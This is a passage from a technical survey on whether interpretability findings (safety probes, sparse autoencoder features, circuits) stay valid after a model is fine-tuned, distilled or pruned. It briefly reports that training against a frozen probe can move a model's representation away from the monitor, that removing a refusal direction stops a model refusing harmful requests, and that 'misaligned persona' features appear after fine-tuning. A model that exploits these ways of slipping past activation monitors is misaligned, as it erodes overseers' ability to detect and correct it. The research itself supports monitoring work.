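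A real update is more complicated than the two-dimensional example. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) tracked probes as their model continued to train and found that their performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. A rotation alone recovered about half of the drift. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions.

The same paper describes a case of erasure. After one training objective pulled the model's activations toward an approximate reconstruction of themselves, even newly trained probes lost accuracy, which means the information was no longer there. Drift and erasure can also occur together, which may be why refitting only partly restored the probe in the reinforcement-learning run on coding tasks described earlier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that optimizing a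 model against a frozen probe can move the representation away from that probe, while a probe updated alongside the model can still read the signal.

### Why some frozen probes keep working

Other frozen probes have kept working after much heavier training than Duan's adapters received. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. Each model's developer had turned it into a chat model, and DeepSeek had turned it into a reasoning model by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to both successors.

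The probes separated safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt missing from its training data, so memorizing particular alarming words would not have helped. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 from the base model to its successors, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts from other sources.

Tsatsos found that the representation had still changed. The direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones rotated by 17° to 35°. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

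Rotations of this size did little damage for two reasons. First, if the two classes form equal round clouds and only the angle changes, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d′, which is 87% at 30°. Near an AUC of 0.93, that loss would lower the AUC by only about 0.03. Second, the distilled models' probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles. This suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores, although the comparison rests on four models and the chat models showed no consistent advantage.

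The successors also separated the two classes slightly better than the base models did, which hid some of the frozen probes' loss. In all eight cases, the frozen probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 AUC below a new probe trained on the successor, so refitting would have improved every probe a little, even though none appeared to need it.

### Whether the two results conflict

Duan and Tsatsos disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Both used XSTest, and the median change for Duan's XSTest probes was only −0.005. Duan's large percentages come mostly from properties that Tsatsos did not study. The headline numbers also depend on the criteria used, because a probe can lose several hundredths of AUC without passing Duan's threshold.

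The choice of data doesn't explain everything. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated Duan's test on XSTest with two Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the models on refusals lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by about 0.05 to 0.10. The updates used only 256 or 512 examples, so the size of the training set can't explain why these probes did worse than Tsatsos's.

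The choice of layer does not fully explain this either. Tsatsos selected a promising layer in each base model, while Duan and Bakker and Louizos averaged results over six fixed layers. But when Tsatsos checked every layer with a simpler probe, which reads the direction between the class averages, the largest loss at any layer was 0.030.

A more promising explanation is where in the text the probes read. Duan's probes read only the last token before a chat model answers. Tsatsos entered the prompts as plain text, without chat markers, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos's chat models therefore ran outside their normal format, in a setting closer to the base model's.

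*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation with probes for the authorship of a text. When probes trained on base models were applied to the post-trained versions, their average loss at positions inside the text was at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth. They transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even probes trained separately on each version read authorship less well at that position after post-training, for at least one collection of texts. Duan found a related difference in 12 cases, where probes lost 0.082 AUC on the response and 0.030 on the prompt. Settling the question would require probing both positions in the same updated models, on the same prompts.

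Tsatsos's result may also be specific to the property tested. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites an experiment by Das and Fioretto, who moved probes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version and found lower accuracy at most layers. However, accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so it can fall even when AUC does not.

The available evidence therefore gives no general survival rate for direction claims. The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe. Duan had more success with a predictor that combined the type of update, the layer, the probe's original quality and the geometry of the old activations. For types of update absent from its training data, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC. This is accurate enough to choose which probes to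 test first, but Duan warns against using the predictor to replace measurement.

### Coordinates relative to anchor examples

If drift were a pure rotation, a better choice of coordinates would make a probe immune to it. The method that Bakker and Louizos use starts with a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describes each activation by its angles to the activations of those anchors:

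r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))].

Rotating every activation leaves these angles unchanged, because (Ru) · (Rv) = u · v for any rotation R. In the two-dimensional example, the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1) are about 53° apart before and after the update. A probe that reads r(x) would therefore give the same scores after any rotation, provided the updated model processes the anchors again.

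Bakker and Louizos applied this idea to the fine-tuned Qwen models. Their best version concatenated the activations from six layers before computing the angles. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUC fell by 0.001 to 0.012, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.033 to 0.042, compared with 0.080 to 0.098.

The best results came from the anchors' old activations, which the update had not rotated, so cancelling rotations does not seem to be the main reason for this success. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the six-layer probe often did about the same and sometimes did worse. The benefit may come partly from reading six layers at once, because the single-layer version did worse than ordinary probes in most settings on the larger model. Recomputing the anchors usually helped the single-layer version.

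Relative coordinates also help when developers replace a model entirely, because the number of coordinates depends on the number of anchors, not the size of the network. Ordinary probes for trivia questions performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though both models have layers of the same width, while anchored probes transferred well. In the wider tests, transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of the original above-chance AUC (AUC minus 0.5) on average, depending on the task.

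These averages include some complete failures. A transferred probe for whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct reached an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the property was linearly readable in that model, but the transferred direction failed to read it even in the shared coordinates.

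### Better alignment can make a probe worse

The alternative to shared coordinates is to map one model's activations onto another's, as in Duan's repair. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found across 30 pairings of six models that the map with the closest match did not transfer probes best.

They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through each pair of models. The simplest of their maps, called orthogonal Procrustes, chooses the matrix R that minimizes

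Σᵢ |Raᵢ − bᵢ|²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i, measured from their averages. R may rotate and reflect the activations but not stretch them. The more flexible maps, which included ridge regression and neural networks, were free to stretch and shrink. They matched held-out sentences better, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation. A cosine of 1 would mean that the directions matched exactly. Yet the rotation gave a median AUC of 0.88 across four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the flexible maps. Raising the number of sentences to 20,000 didn't reverse the order.

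The flexible maps do worse because a direction can matter to a probe while contributing little to the overall match. Ridge regression penalizes large entries in the map, which shrinks weak directions more than strong ones. If two models had identical activations, the fitted map would multiply each direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the total squared size of the activations along that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 6, it would shrink a direction with v = 100 to 94% and one with v = 1 to 14%. A probe with weights of 1 and 7 on these directions would then act almost as if the weights were equal.

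Alpman and Altun measured this effect in real models. The strongest quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variation in the 20,000 sentences, but about 40% of a maths probe's squared weights lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression compressed the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. A rotation compresses none of the directions it maps, so it disturbs the probe less even though it matches less well overall.

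The text used to fit a map also affects how well probes transfer. Replacing encyclopedia-style sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the AUC of a probe for malicious instructions from 0.78 to 0.89. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) similarly found that maps fitted with prompts from the task transferred probes for sentiment and truthfulness in every direction between base and chat models. Maps fitted on general text transferred a probe for science questions poorly into base models.

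These results mostly concern different models, so they do not show that a rotation is also the best repair after an update. An updated model starts much closer to its predecessor, and the probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* needed more than a rotation to recover fully. The method of checking does carry over. A probe has to be tested on labelled examples of the property, because neither a good match between activations nor a small angle between directions shows that it works.

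A poor match between directions does not show that a probe fails, either. On the maths task, the transferred probe and one trained on the new model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, an angle of about 83°. The transferred probe still kept about 95% of the above-chance AUC, although such a rotation would have ruined the probe in the two-dimensional example. A layer with thousands of dimensions can have many directions that rank the same prompts in nearly the same order.

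When a probe predicts a model's own behaviour, labels collected from one model may be wrong for another, whether the probe is frozen or refitted. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Transfer to another model lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. Much of the loss occurred because the models changed their answers on different prompts. Fine-tuning could cause the same problem. If an update changes which requests a model refuses, researchers have to record its new refusals before they can tell whether a probe still predicts them.

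## Claims about features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each direction stands for. A probe, by contrast, detects one property that a researcher has chosen in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used a common type called TopK, which processes an activation vector x in three steps:

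1. Subtract a constant vector b from x, then give each dictionary item a score by multiplying the result by that item's encoder weights and adding a constant.
2. Keep the k highest scores and set the others to zero. The resulting list of numbers z is the code, and an item fires if its entry is above zero.
3. Multiply each item's direction dᵢ by its entry in the code, and add everything up to get the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.

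Training adjusts the encoder weights, directions and constants to reduce the squared error |x − x̂|². Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion tokens of text and 65,536 items, of which only k = 100 can fire at once. Because of this limit, each item tends to specialize, for example in Python code. Researchers label an item by reading the texts on which it fires. In other types of sparse autoencoder, an item fires whenever its score passes a learned threshold, so the number of active items varies.

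### Three parts of a feature claim

The claim that item 512 is a Python feature has three parts:

- *Existence:* the layer's activations contain a component along item 512's direction.
- *Firing:* the item fires on Python code and rarely on other text.
- *Effect:* adding this component makes the model more likely to write Python, and removing it makes Python less likely.

The autoencoder's dictionary is stored in a separate file from the model, so item 512 stays in the dictionary after any update to the model. The claim that the feature exists is therefore about the model's activations.

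Each part of the claim can fail while the others hold. If an update makes the model add the component to its activations on all text, the item fires on all text, but its effect may be unchanged. If a later layer stops using the direction, only the effect disappears. If the direction rotates slightly, the encoder weights may still pick out Python code even though the item's own direction no longer matches the component.

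Existence claims are hard to recheck with a new dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries even when the model has not changed. If item 512 has no counterpart in a dictionary trained after an update, the update may not be the reason. A refit check therefore needs a control, such as two dictionaries trained on the old model, to show how much dictionaries differ without an update.

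*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of this instability to a few coordinates with extremely large values. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct the component they form exactly in infinitely many ways, so each training run divides it among different items. The paper's remedy is to remove this component before training and add it back to the output.

### Old dictionaries on updated models

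The usual check with a frozen dictionary measures how well the old dictionary reconstructs the updated model's activations. Its score, the unexplained variance, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variation in the activations.

In the first transfer tests, in 2024, sparse autoencoders trained on base models usually worked on the chat versions too. On Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, replacing the chat model's activations with the base model autoencoder's reconstructions harmed its predictions about as little as using an autoencoder trained on the chat model. These results exclude tokens with unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, on which transfer failed. Transfer also failed completely on the first version of Gemma-2b, where fine-tuning had changed the weights far more than in the other models.

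Galichin and colleagues extended the test to six pairs of base and chat models, at three depths each. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than the change in weights.

Other updates gave similar results. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base version worked on the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) set half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B to zero. With the pruning method Wanda, the unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024.

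A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct activations well after large changes in which features fire, or how strongly. When the same study removed the smallest weights, the unexplained variance was still only 0.077, but the average number of features firing per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Very large activations can hide such changes. If one direction carries 90% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs only that direction leaves only 0.1 unexplained.

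A dictionary may also have missed much of what the original model was doing. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts on interpretability, estimates that inserting a dictionary at one layer usually makes a model predict text no better than one trained with a tenth of the computing power or less. Common scores obscure this. One reply describes a model whose prediction error is 2 normally, 3 with the dictionary inserted, and 13 with the layer's activations set to zero. The dictionary recovers 10 of the 11 points lost by zeroing, or 91%, even though an increase from 2 to 3 is severe.

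*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict successful transfer. Prasanth K subtracted Gemma-2-9B's original activations from those of the same model with a LoRA adapter, then passed the difference through a dictionary trained on the base model. In all 24 combinations of layer and adapter size, the reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. But the dictionary had learned to reconstruct whole activations, and because it applies thresholds, passing the difference through it gives a different result from reconstructing both activations and then subtracting.

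Prasanth K also trained new dictionaries on the differences. On average, a new direction's closest match in the base dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.07. Prasanth K compares this with zero for random directions, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would also have a similarity of about 0.07. A match at chance level could mean that the adapter uses new directions, or that most directions in the new dictionary stayed close to their random starting values.

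### Features that fire on different inputs

Galichin and colleagues argue that an old dictionary keeps working because fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran base and chat models on the same text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the dictionary captured part of what had changed.

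They then compared which items fired in each model. The number that fired in both models, divided by the number that fired in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active items per model, roughly 18 to 67 were shared. The overlap is probably higher on ordinary tokens, because the tokens tested were selected for having changed most.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether such changes matter in a case study on refusal. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones gives a refusal direction. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They selected the 64 dictionary items that fired most selectively on harmful requests in the chat model, then did the same for the base model. Only 5 items were in both sets.

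They combined each set of items into the best approximation of the refusal direction and used it to change the chat model's activations.

| | Items selected in the chat model | Items selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful requests after removal (1.0 before) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

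The 64 items from the chat model therefore control much of its refusal behaviour, and the dictionary contained all of them before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that claims about when these items fire became false while the directions remained useful. Fine-tuning may still have added new directions, because a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. Some of the difference in firing may also come from the prompt format, since only the chat model received its usual chat markers.

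### Similar activations with different codes

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that fine-tuning can change a model's sparse autoencoder codes much more than the activations they are computed from. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, maths, refusal and tool use. After training on logical inference, the activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while the codes from an unchanged sparse autoencoder had a similarity of 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the codes.

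Both measurements can be right. Consider a layer with three units and a dictionary with two items. The dictionary subtracts b = (10, 0, 0). Item 1 then reads the second coordinate and item 2 reads the third, and each fires only if its score is above 1.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the update | (10, 2, 0) | (10, 1.1, 0.9) |
| Activation after the update | (10, 0, 2) | (10, 0.9, 1.1) |
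| Cosine similarity of the activations | 0.96 | over 0.999 |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting b | 0 | 0.98 |
| Code before and after | (2, 0), then (0, 2) | (1.1, 0), then (0, 1.1) |
| Cosine similarity of the codes | 0 | 0 |

In case A, the model has replaced one feature with another. The activations look similar only because they share a large constant part. The dictionary reconstructs both exactly. In case B, the activation has hardly changed, but two scores have crossed the threshold, so the code has changed much more than the activation.

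Chopra interprets the gap as substantial semantic drift, which fits case A. But Chopra compared activations without subtracting their average, so part of the gap could come from threshold crossings, as in case B. Subtracting the average first would help separate the two explanations.

TopK dictionaries have a similar problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that because the number of active items is fixed, each newly active item forces another to switch off. Some of the low overlap in Galichin and colleagues' results may therefore reflect small changes in ranking, but ranking changes alone would not explain why the items selected in the chat model controlled refusal so much better.

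### When two features count as the same

Even with perfect measurements, researchers have to decide how much a feature can change and still be the same feature. In a debate about this in his posts, Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is a combination of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which also applies to houses.

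Bushnaq's original point was that no dictionary can give the right values for all 1,050 features at once. The animal features alone add up to the whole activation, as do the attribute features, so including both at full strength would give twice the activation.

A commenter objected that such a model has no basic concept of an elephant, and used fine-tuning to show why this matters. Suppose the model later learns which animal names score well in Scrabble. The old circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" still checks for grey, big, mammal and so on, because the new data contained nothing about fear. A circuit that forms during fine-tuning checks for the same attributes plus a high Scrabble score. It would then be hard to describe the model with a tool that had labelled the first combination "elephant". If the model instead had a separate elephant component that did not depend on any facts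 about elephants, both circuits could use it.

Bushnaq agreed that a tool would be bad if it treated the two circuits as reading the same feature, but denied that the problem was specific to this kind of model. Even in a model with a separate elephant direction, fine-tuning could shift that direction slightly to reduce interference with new features. New circuits might then read the shifted direction while some old ones still read the original. Bushnaq thought a good tool should report two related but distinct directions, whether or not the difference between them means anything.

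In practice, a change to a feature can be hard to detect because its direction may barely move. If "elephant" combines 50 perpendicular attributes in equal amounts, and an update adds the word's Scrabble score as a fifty-first in the same amount, the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of √(50/51), or about 0.99. Most similarity thresholds would count them as the same. A claim about which inputs activate the feature could also survive, because both directions would respond to ordinary mentions of elephants. But the claim that both circuits read the same variable would be false, and an input with every elephant attribute except the Scrabble score could reveal the difference. A claim that a feature is "the same" after an update therefore needs a tolerance, and it should specify whether it concerns the direction, the inputs or the circuits that use the feature.

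### Comparing a model before and after an update

Researchers can also look for features that changed, rather than choosing one in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared sparse codes before and after fine-tuning that made models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. Galichin and colleagues cite this as further evidence for feature drift, because these features already existed in the base model and fine-tuning amplified them.

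Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simpler comparison, without a dictionary. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generated text. With the difference added, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

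An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of fine-tuning for 91% of 33 narrowly trained models. The best agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with fifty questions.

If a weight update shifts a model's activations by an average of δ, that average shift adds wᵢ · δ to the pre-activation of feature i on every input, where wᵢ is the feature's encoder weights. Researchers rechecking claims about features can use this to predict which features will fire more often before running any new tests.

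Feature claims can fail after an update even when the average shift in activations is small. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of broad chat tuning in the average shift, and mixing ordinary text into narrow training data removed most of the traces that narrow training left. Changes that push activations one way on some inputs and the opposite way on others can cancel out in the average. A comparison on random web text could also easily miss changes specific to certain inputs, such as the change in how the refusal items in Gemma-2-2B respond to harmful requests.

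### Features that fade or that later layers misread

A feature can also stay in the activations while the rest of the network stops using it correctly. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) use this possibility in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* to explain why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. They describe a feature with a vector φ, which gives its direction and strength in the activations, and a readout vector r, which later layers use to read the feature. If φ and r are both (1, 0), the reading is r · φ = 1.

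Further training can rotate φ or shrink it. After a rotation, r misreads the feature just as a frozen probe would, and realigning r restores the reading. If φ shrinks to (0.2, 0), multiplying r by 5 restores the reading, but it also amplifies any other feature that overlaps with this one. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i by its allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

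where the sum covers all features, including i itself. With a second feature at (0.6, 0.8), the first feature's capacity falls from 0.74 to 0.1 when it shrinks. Later layers can correct a misreading, but they cannot recover lost capacity.

To find out which problem is more common, Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared code for several versions of a network and a separate set of directions for each. They then built new readouts from the updated directions, which would have restored performance on the old tasks if misreading had been the main problem. Accuracy recovered only for the first task and barely improved for the others, so fading seems to have caused most of the loss. They used one small classifier and call the results preliminary.

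Their mathematical model also predicts that a feature that never fires on the fine-tuning data receives no update, unless the training method steadily shrinks all weights. It predicts the largest changes in features that fire on that data but previously supported the opposite answer. This is a reason to first recheck the features that fire on the fine-tuning data.

Claims about features unrelated to the new training also need rechecking. When Masip and colleagues added layers to the model, it forgot old tasks even if the new ones used entirely different features. Chopra found that after fine-tuning on logical inference, which involves no programming, 4 of the 10 most disrupted items at layer 22 were related to code.

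## Claims about circuits

A feature affects what a model does only if later parts of the network use it. A circuit claim covers the whole route from input to output.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

A standard test case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a capable model completes with "Mary". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, test a proposed circuit for this task in three steps:

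1. Run the model on the sentence, and on a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John".
2. Run the original sentence again, but replace the activations outside the circuit with their values from the corrupted run.
3. Check whether the model still prefers "Mary".

If it does, the circuit is faithful. A common score is

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M),

where F(M) is the performance of the whole model and F(C) is its performance when only the circuit C is intact.

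Researchers can find a circuit by replacing one connection at a time and keeping those whose replacement changes the answer. Large models have too many connections for this, so Tigges and colleagues estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to that activation. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

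The |x1 − x2| network illustrates such a test used as a frozen check. On (3, 1) the output is 2, and the claimed circuit is unit 1 alone. The corrupted input is (2, 2). Unit 2 is 0 on that input, so replacing its activation with this value leaves the output at 2, and the circuit passes. After the fourth update, units 2 and 3 are both 2 on (2, 2). The same test now gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, so the circuit fails, although the intact network still outputs 2 on (3, 1).

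The result also depends on the corrupted input. With (1, 3) instead of (2, 2), unit 2 would hold 2, the output would be 4, and even the original circuit would fail. A recheck after an update should therefore use the same kind of corruption as the original test. Because several circuits can pass the test for the same task, finding a new circuit after an update does not prove that the old one has stopped working.

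### Components, connections and roles

A circuit claim has three parts:

- *Components:* these attention heads and MLPs (blocks of neurons that process each position in the text separately) carry out the task.
- *Connections:* information passes between them along these routes.
- *Roles:* each component does a particular job, such as copying the correct name to the end of the sentence.

A complete list of a circuit's connections also determines its components, so any update that preserves the connections preserves the components too. The reverse is not true, because an update can change how the same components are connected. The components' roles can change independently of both. A head may stay in the circuit but perform a different function, or another head may come to perform its original function.

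### Fine-tuned models that kept the old circuit

The best-known evidence that circuits survive fine-tuning comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, in which a model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in box F") and then completes "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

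| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, old circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of about zero, so the old circuit clearly still worked. Its accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.07 in the two arithmetic models, less than half of those models' total gain of 0.16. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in those models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original ones. The claim that the original 72 heads take part in the task therefore survived, but the claim that they are enough to match the whole model became less accurate.

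The roles survived as well. Some heads find the position of the queried object and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object's name. To test this, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of the position heads with the output those heads gave on a prompt whose answer was at a different position. All four versions of the model then tended to name the object at the new position. Copying the output of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. The base model could therefore still use what the fine-tuned heads produced.

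This is strong evidence about one task that Llama-7B could already do fairly well. The test also left every MLP intact, so it could not detect whether the MLPs' role in the task had changed.

Fine-tuning can change the roles of a circuit's components when the training data directly target those roles. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes fine-tuning on deliberately corrupted versions of the John-and-Mary task. For two of the three versions, the damage came mostly from existing components working differently, and no new mechanism formed to suppress the right answer. In such a case, claims about which components are involved remain true after fine-tuning, but claims about their roles do not.

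### Roles that pass from one head to another

Over longer training, individual heads can lose their roles while the model keeps performing well. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits over 300 billion tokens of pretraining in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, whose training checkpoints are public.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

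Tigges and colleagues also measured whether the overall procedure for the John-and-Mary task stayed the same. They split it into three steps, one of which is copying the right name to the end. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that performed each step and calculated how much of the relevant effect those heads explained. The heads generally explained more than 50%, and more than 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts after the circuit had formed.

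This was a refit check, because the heads could differ at every checkpoint. A frozen check on the name-copying head would have failed after 30 billion tokens. The study therefore supports claims that some head fills a role much more strongly than it supports claims about which head fills it. It covers only pretraining and four simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues expect that results could differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

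### Connections that change when a model learns a new task

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that earlier work had mostly examined tasks the models could already do. They chose five kinds of maths problem, including sequences and least common multiples, on which accuracy started at 16–40%. Fine-tuning with a rank-16 LoRA adapter raised accuracy to 78–97%. They tracked the circuits through training in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

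A circuit can be faithful even when the model mostly gets the answers wrong, because faithfulness is measured against the whole model, not the correct answers. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare circuits from before and after the model learned the task. Between checkpoints, they counted how many components and connections had changed and divided each count by the number in the initial circuit. Connections changed two to three times as fast as components. Most changes were in the middle layers, and changes became less frequent as accuracy levelled off.

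Part of this difference is arithmetic. A circuit of 10 components with every pair connected has 45 connections. Removing one component also removes its 9 connections, so removing 10% of the components removes 20% of the connections. A ratio of two could arise this way without any rewiring among the remaining components. In real circuits, however, the components that are added or removed probably have fewer connections than average, in which case much of the change is rewiring.

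The rewiring at least helped indicate where learning took place. When Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy on sequence problems reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave them to five random layers. The method requires identifying the circuit after fine-tuning, so it needs a complete training run before the one it improves.

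Different kinds of component also change at different rates. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up the changes in the strength of every connection as Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B learned new tasks. Across four tasks on Mistral-7B, the total was two to three times as large for attention components as for MLPs. A circuit claim about factual recall, which relies heavily on MLPs, may therefore last longer than one about copying a pattern, which relies mainly on attention.

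### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training method may matter too. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They searched each resulting model for a new circuit and compared it with the original circuit.

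| | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Share of original circuit heads kept | | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected by chance | | 46% | 51% |

The last row matters because circuits this large overlap considerably by chance. A random selection of 46% of all heads would include about 46% of the original circuit. Supervised fine-tuning therefore kept only 6 percentage points more than chance, and reinforcement learning kept about 17 points more. The methods still differ, but neither circuit resembles the original as closely as the raw percentages suggest.

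Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities but learned the new task more slowly. The cause is uncertain because, according to the description of the method, reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, but the reported training curves show both methods starting with the original circuit intact. If reinforcement learning did start from the supervised model, the result would mean that it restored heads that supervised training had displaced. The comparison also covers only one model and one new task.

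### Why the studies differ

The studies disagree partly because their models differed in how well they could already do the task. Prakash and colleagues studied a skill that Llama-7B largely had, so fine-tuning could improve the existing circuit, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' study had to learn most of the skill. Chen and colleagues likewise found smaller changes on tasks the model had mastered, but fine-tuning still replaced many important components on a pronoun task with an initial accuracy above 85%.

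Larger updates also tend to change circuits more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuning method with fewer trainable parameters than LoRA changed fewer components and connections. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their two training methods preserved similar shares of the circuit while the model had learned little, and that the shares differed only as performance on the new task rose. The change in a model's outputs is a poor guide to how much its circuit has changed. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger change in its output probabilities, yet it kept more of the circuit.

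The same update can look mild or drastic depending on how overlap is measured. If the 175-head circuit in Goat-7B contained all 72 heads from the Llama-7B circuit, 100% of the original heads would remain, but they would make up only about 41% of the new circuit.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of old heads that remain | 72/72 = 100% |
| Shared heads divided by heads in either circuit | 72/175 = 41% |
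| Performance recovered by the old circuit | 89% |

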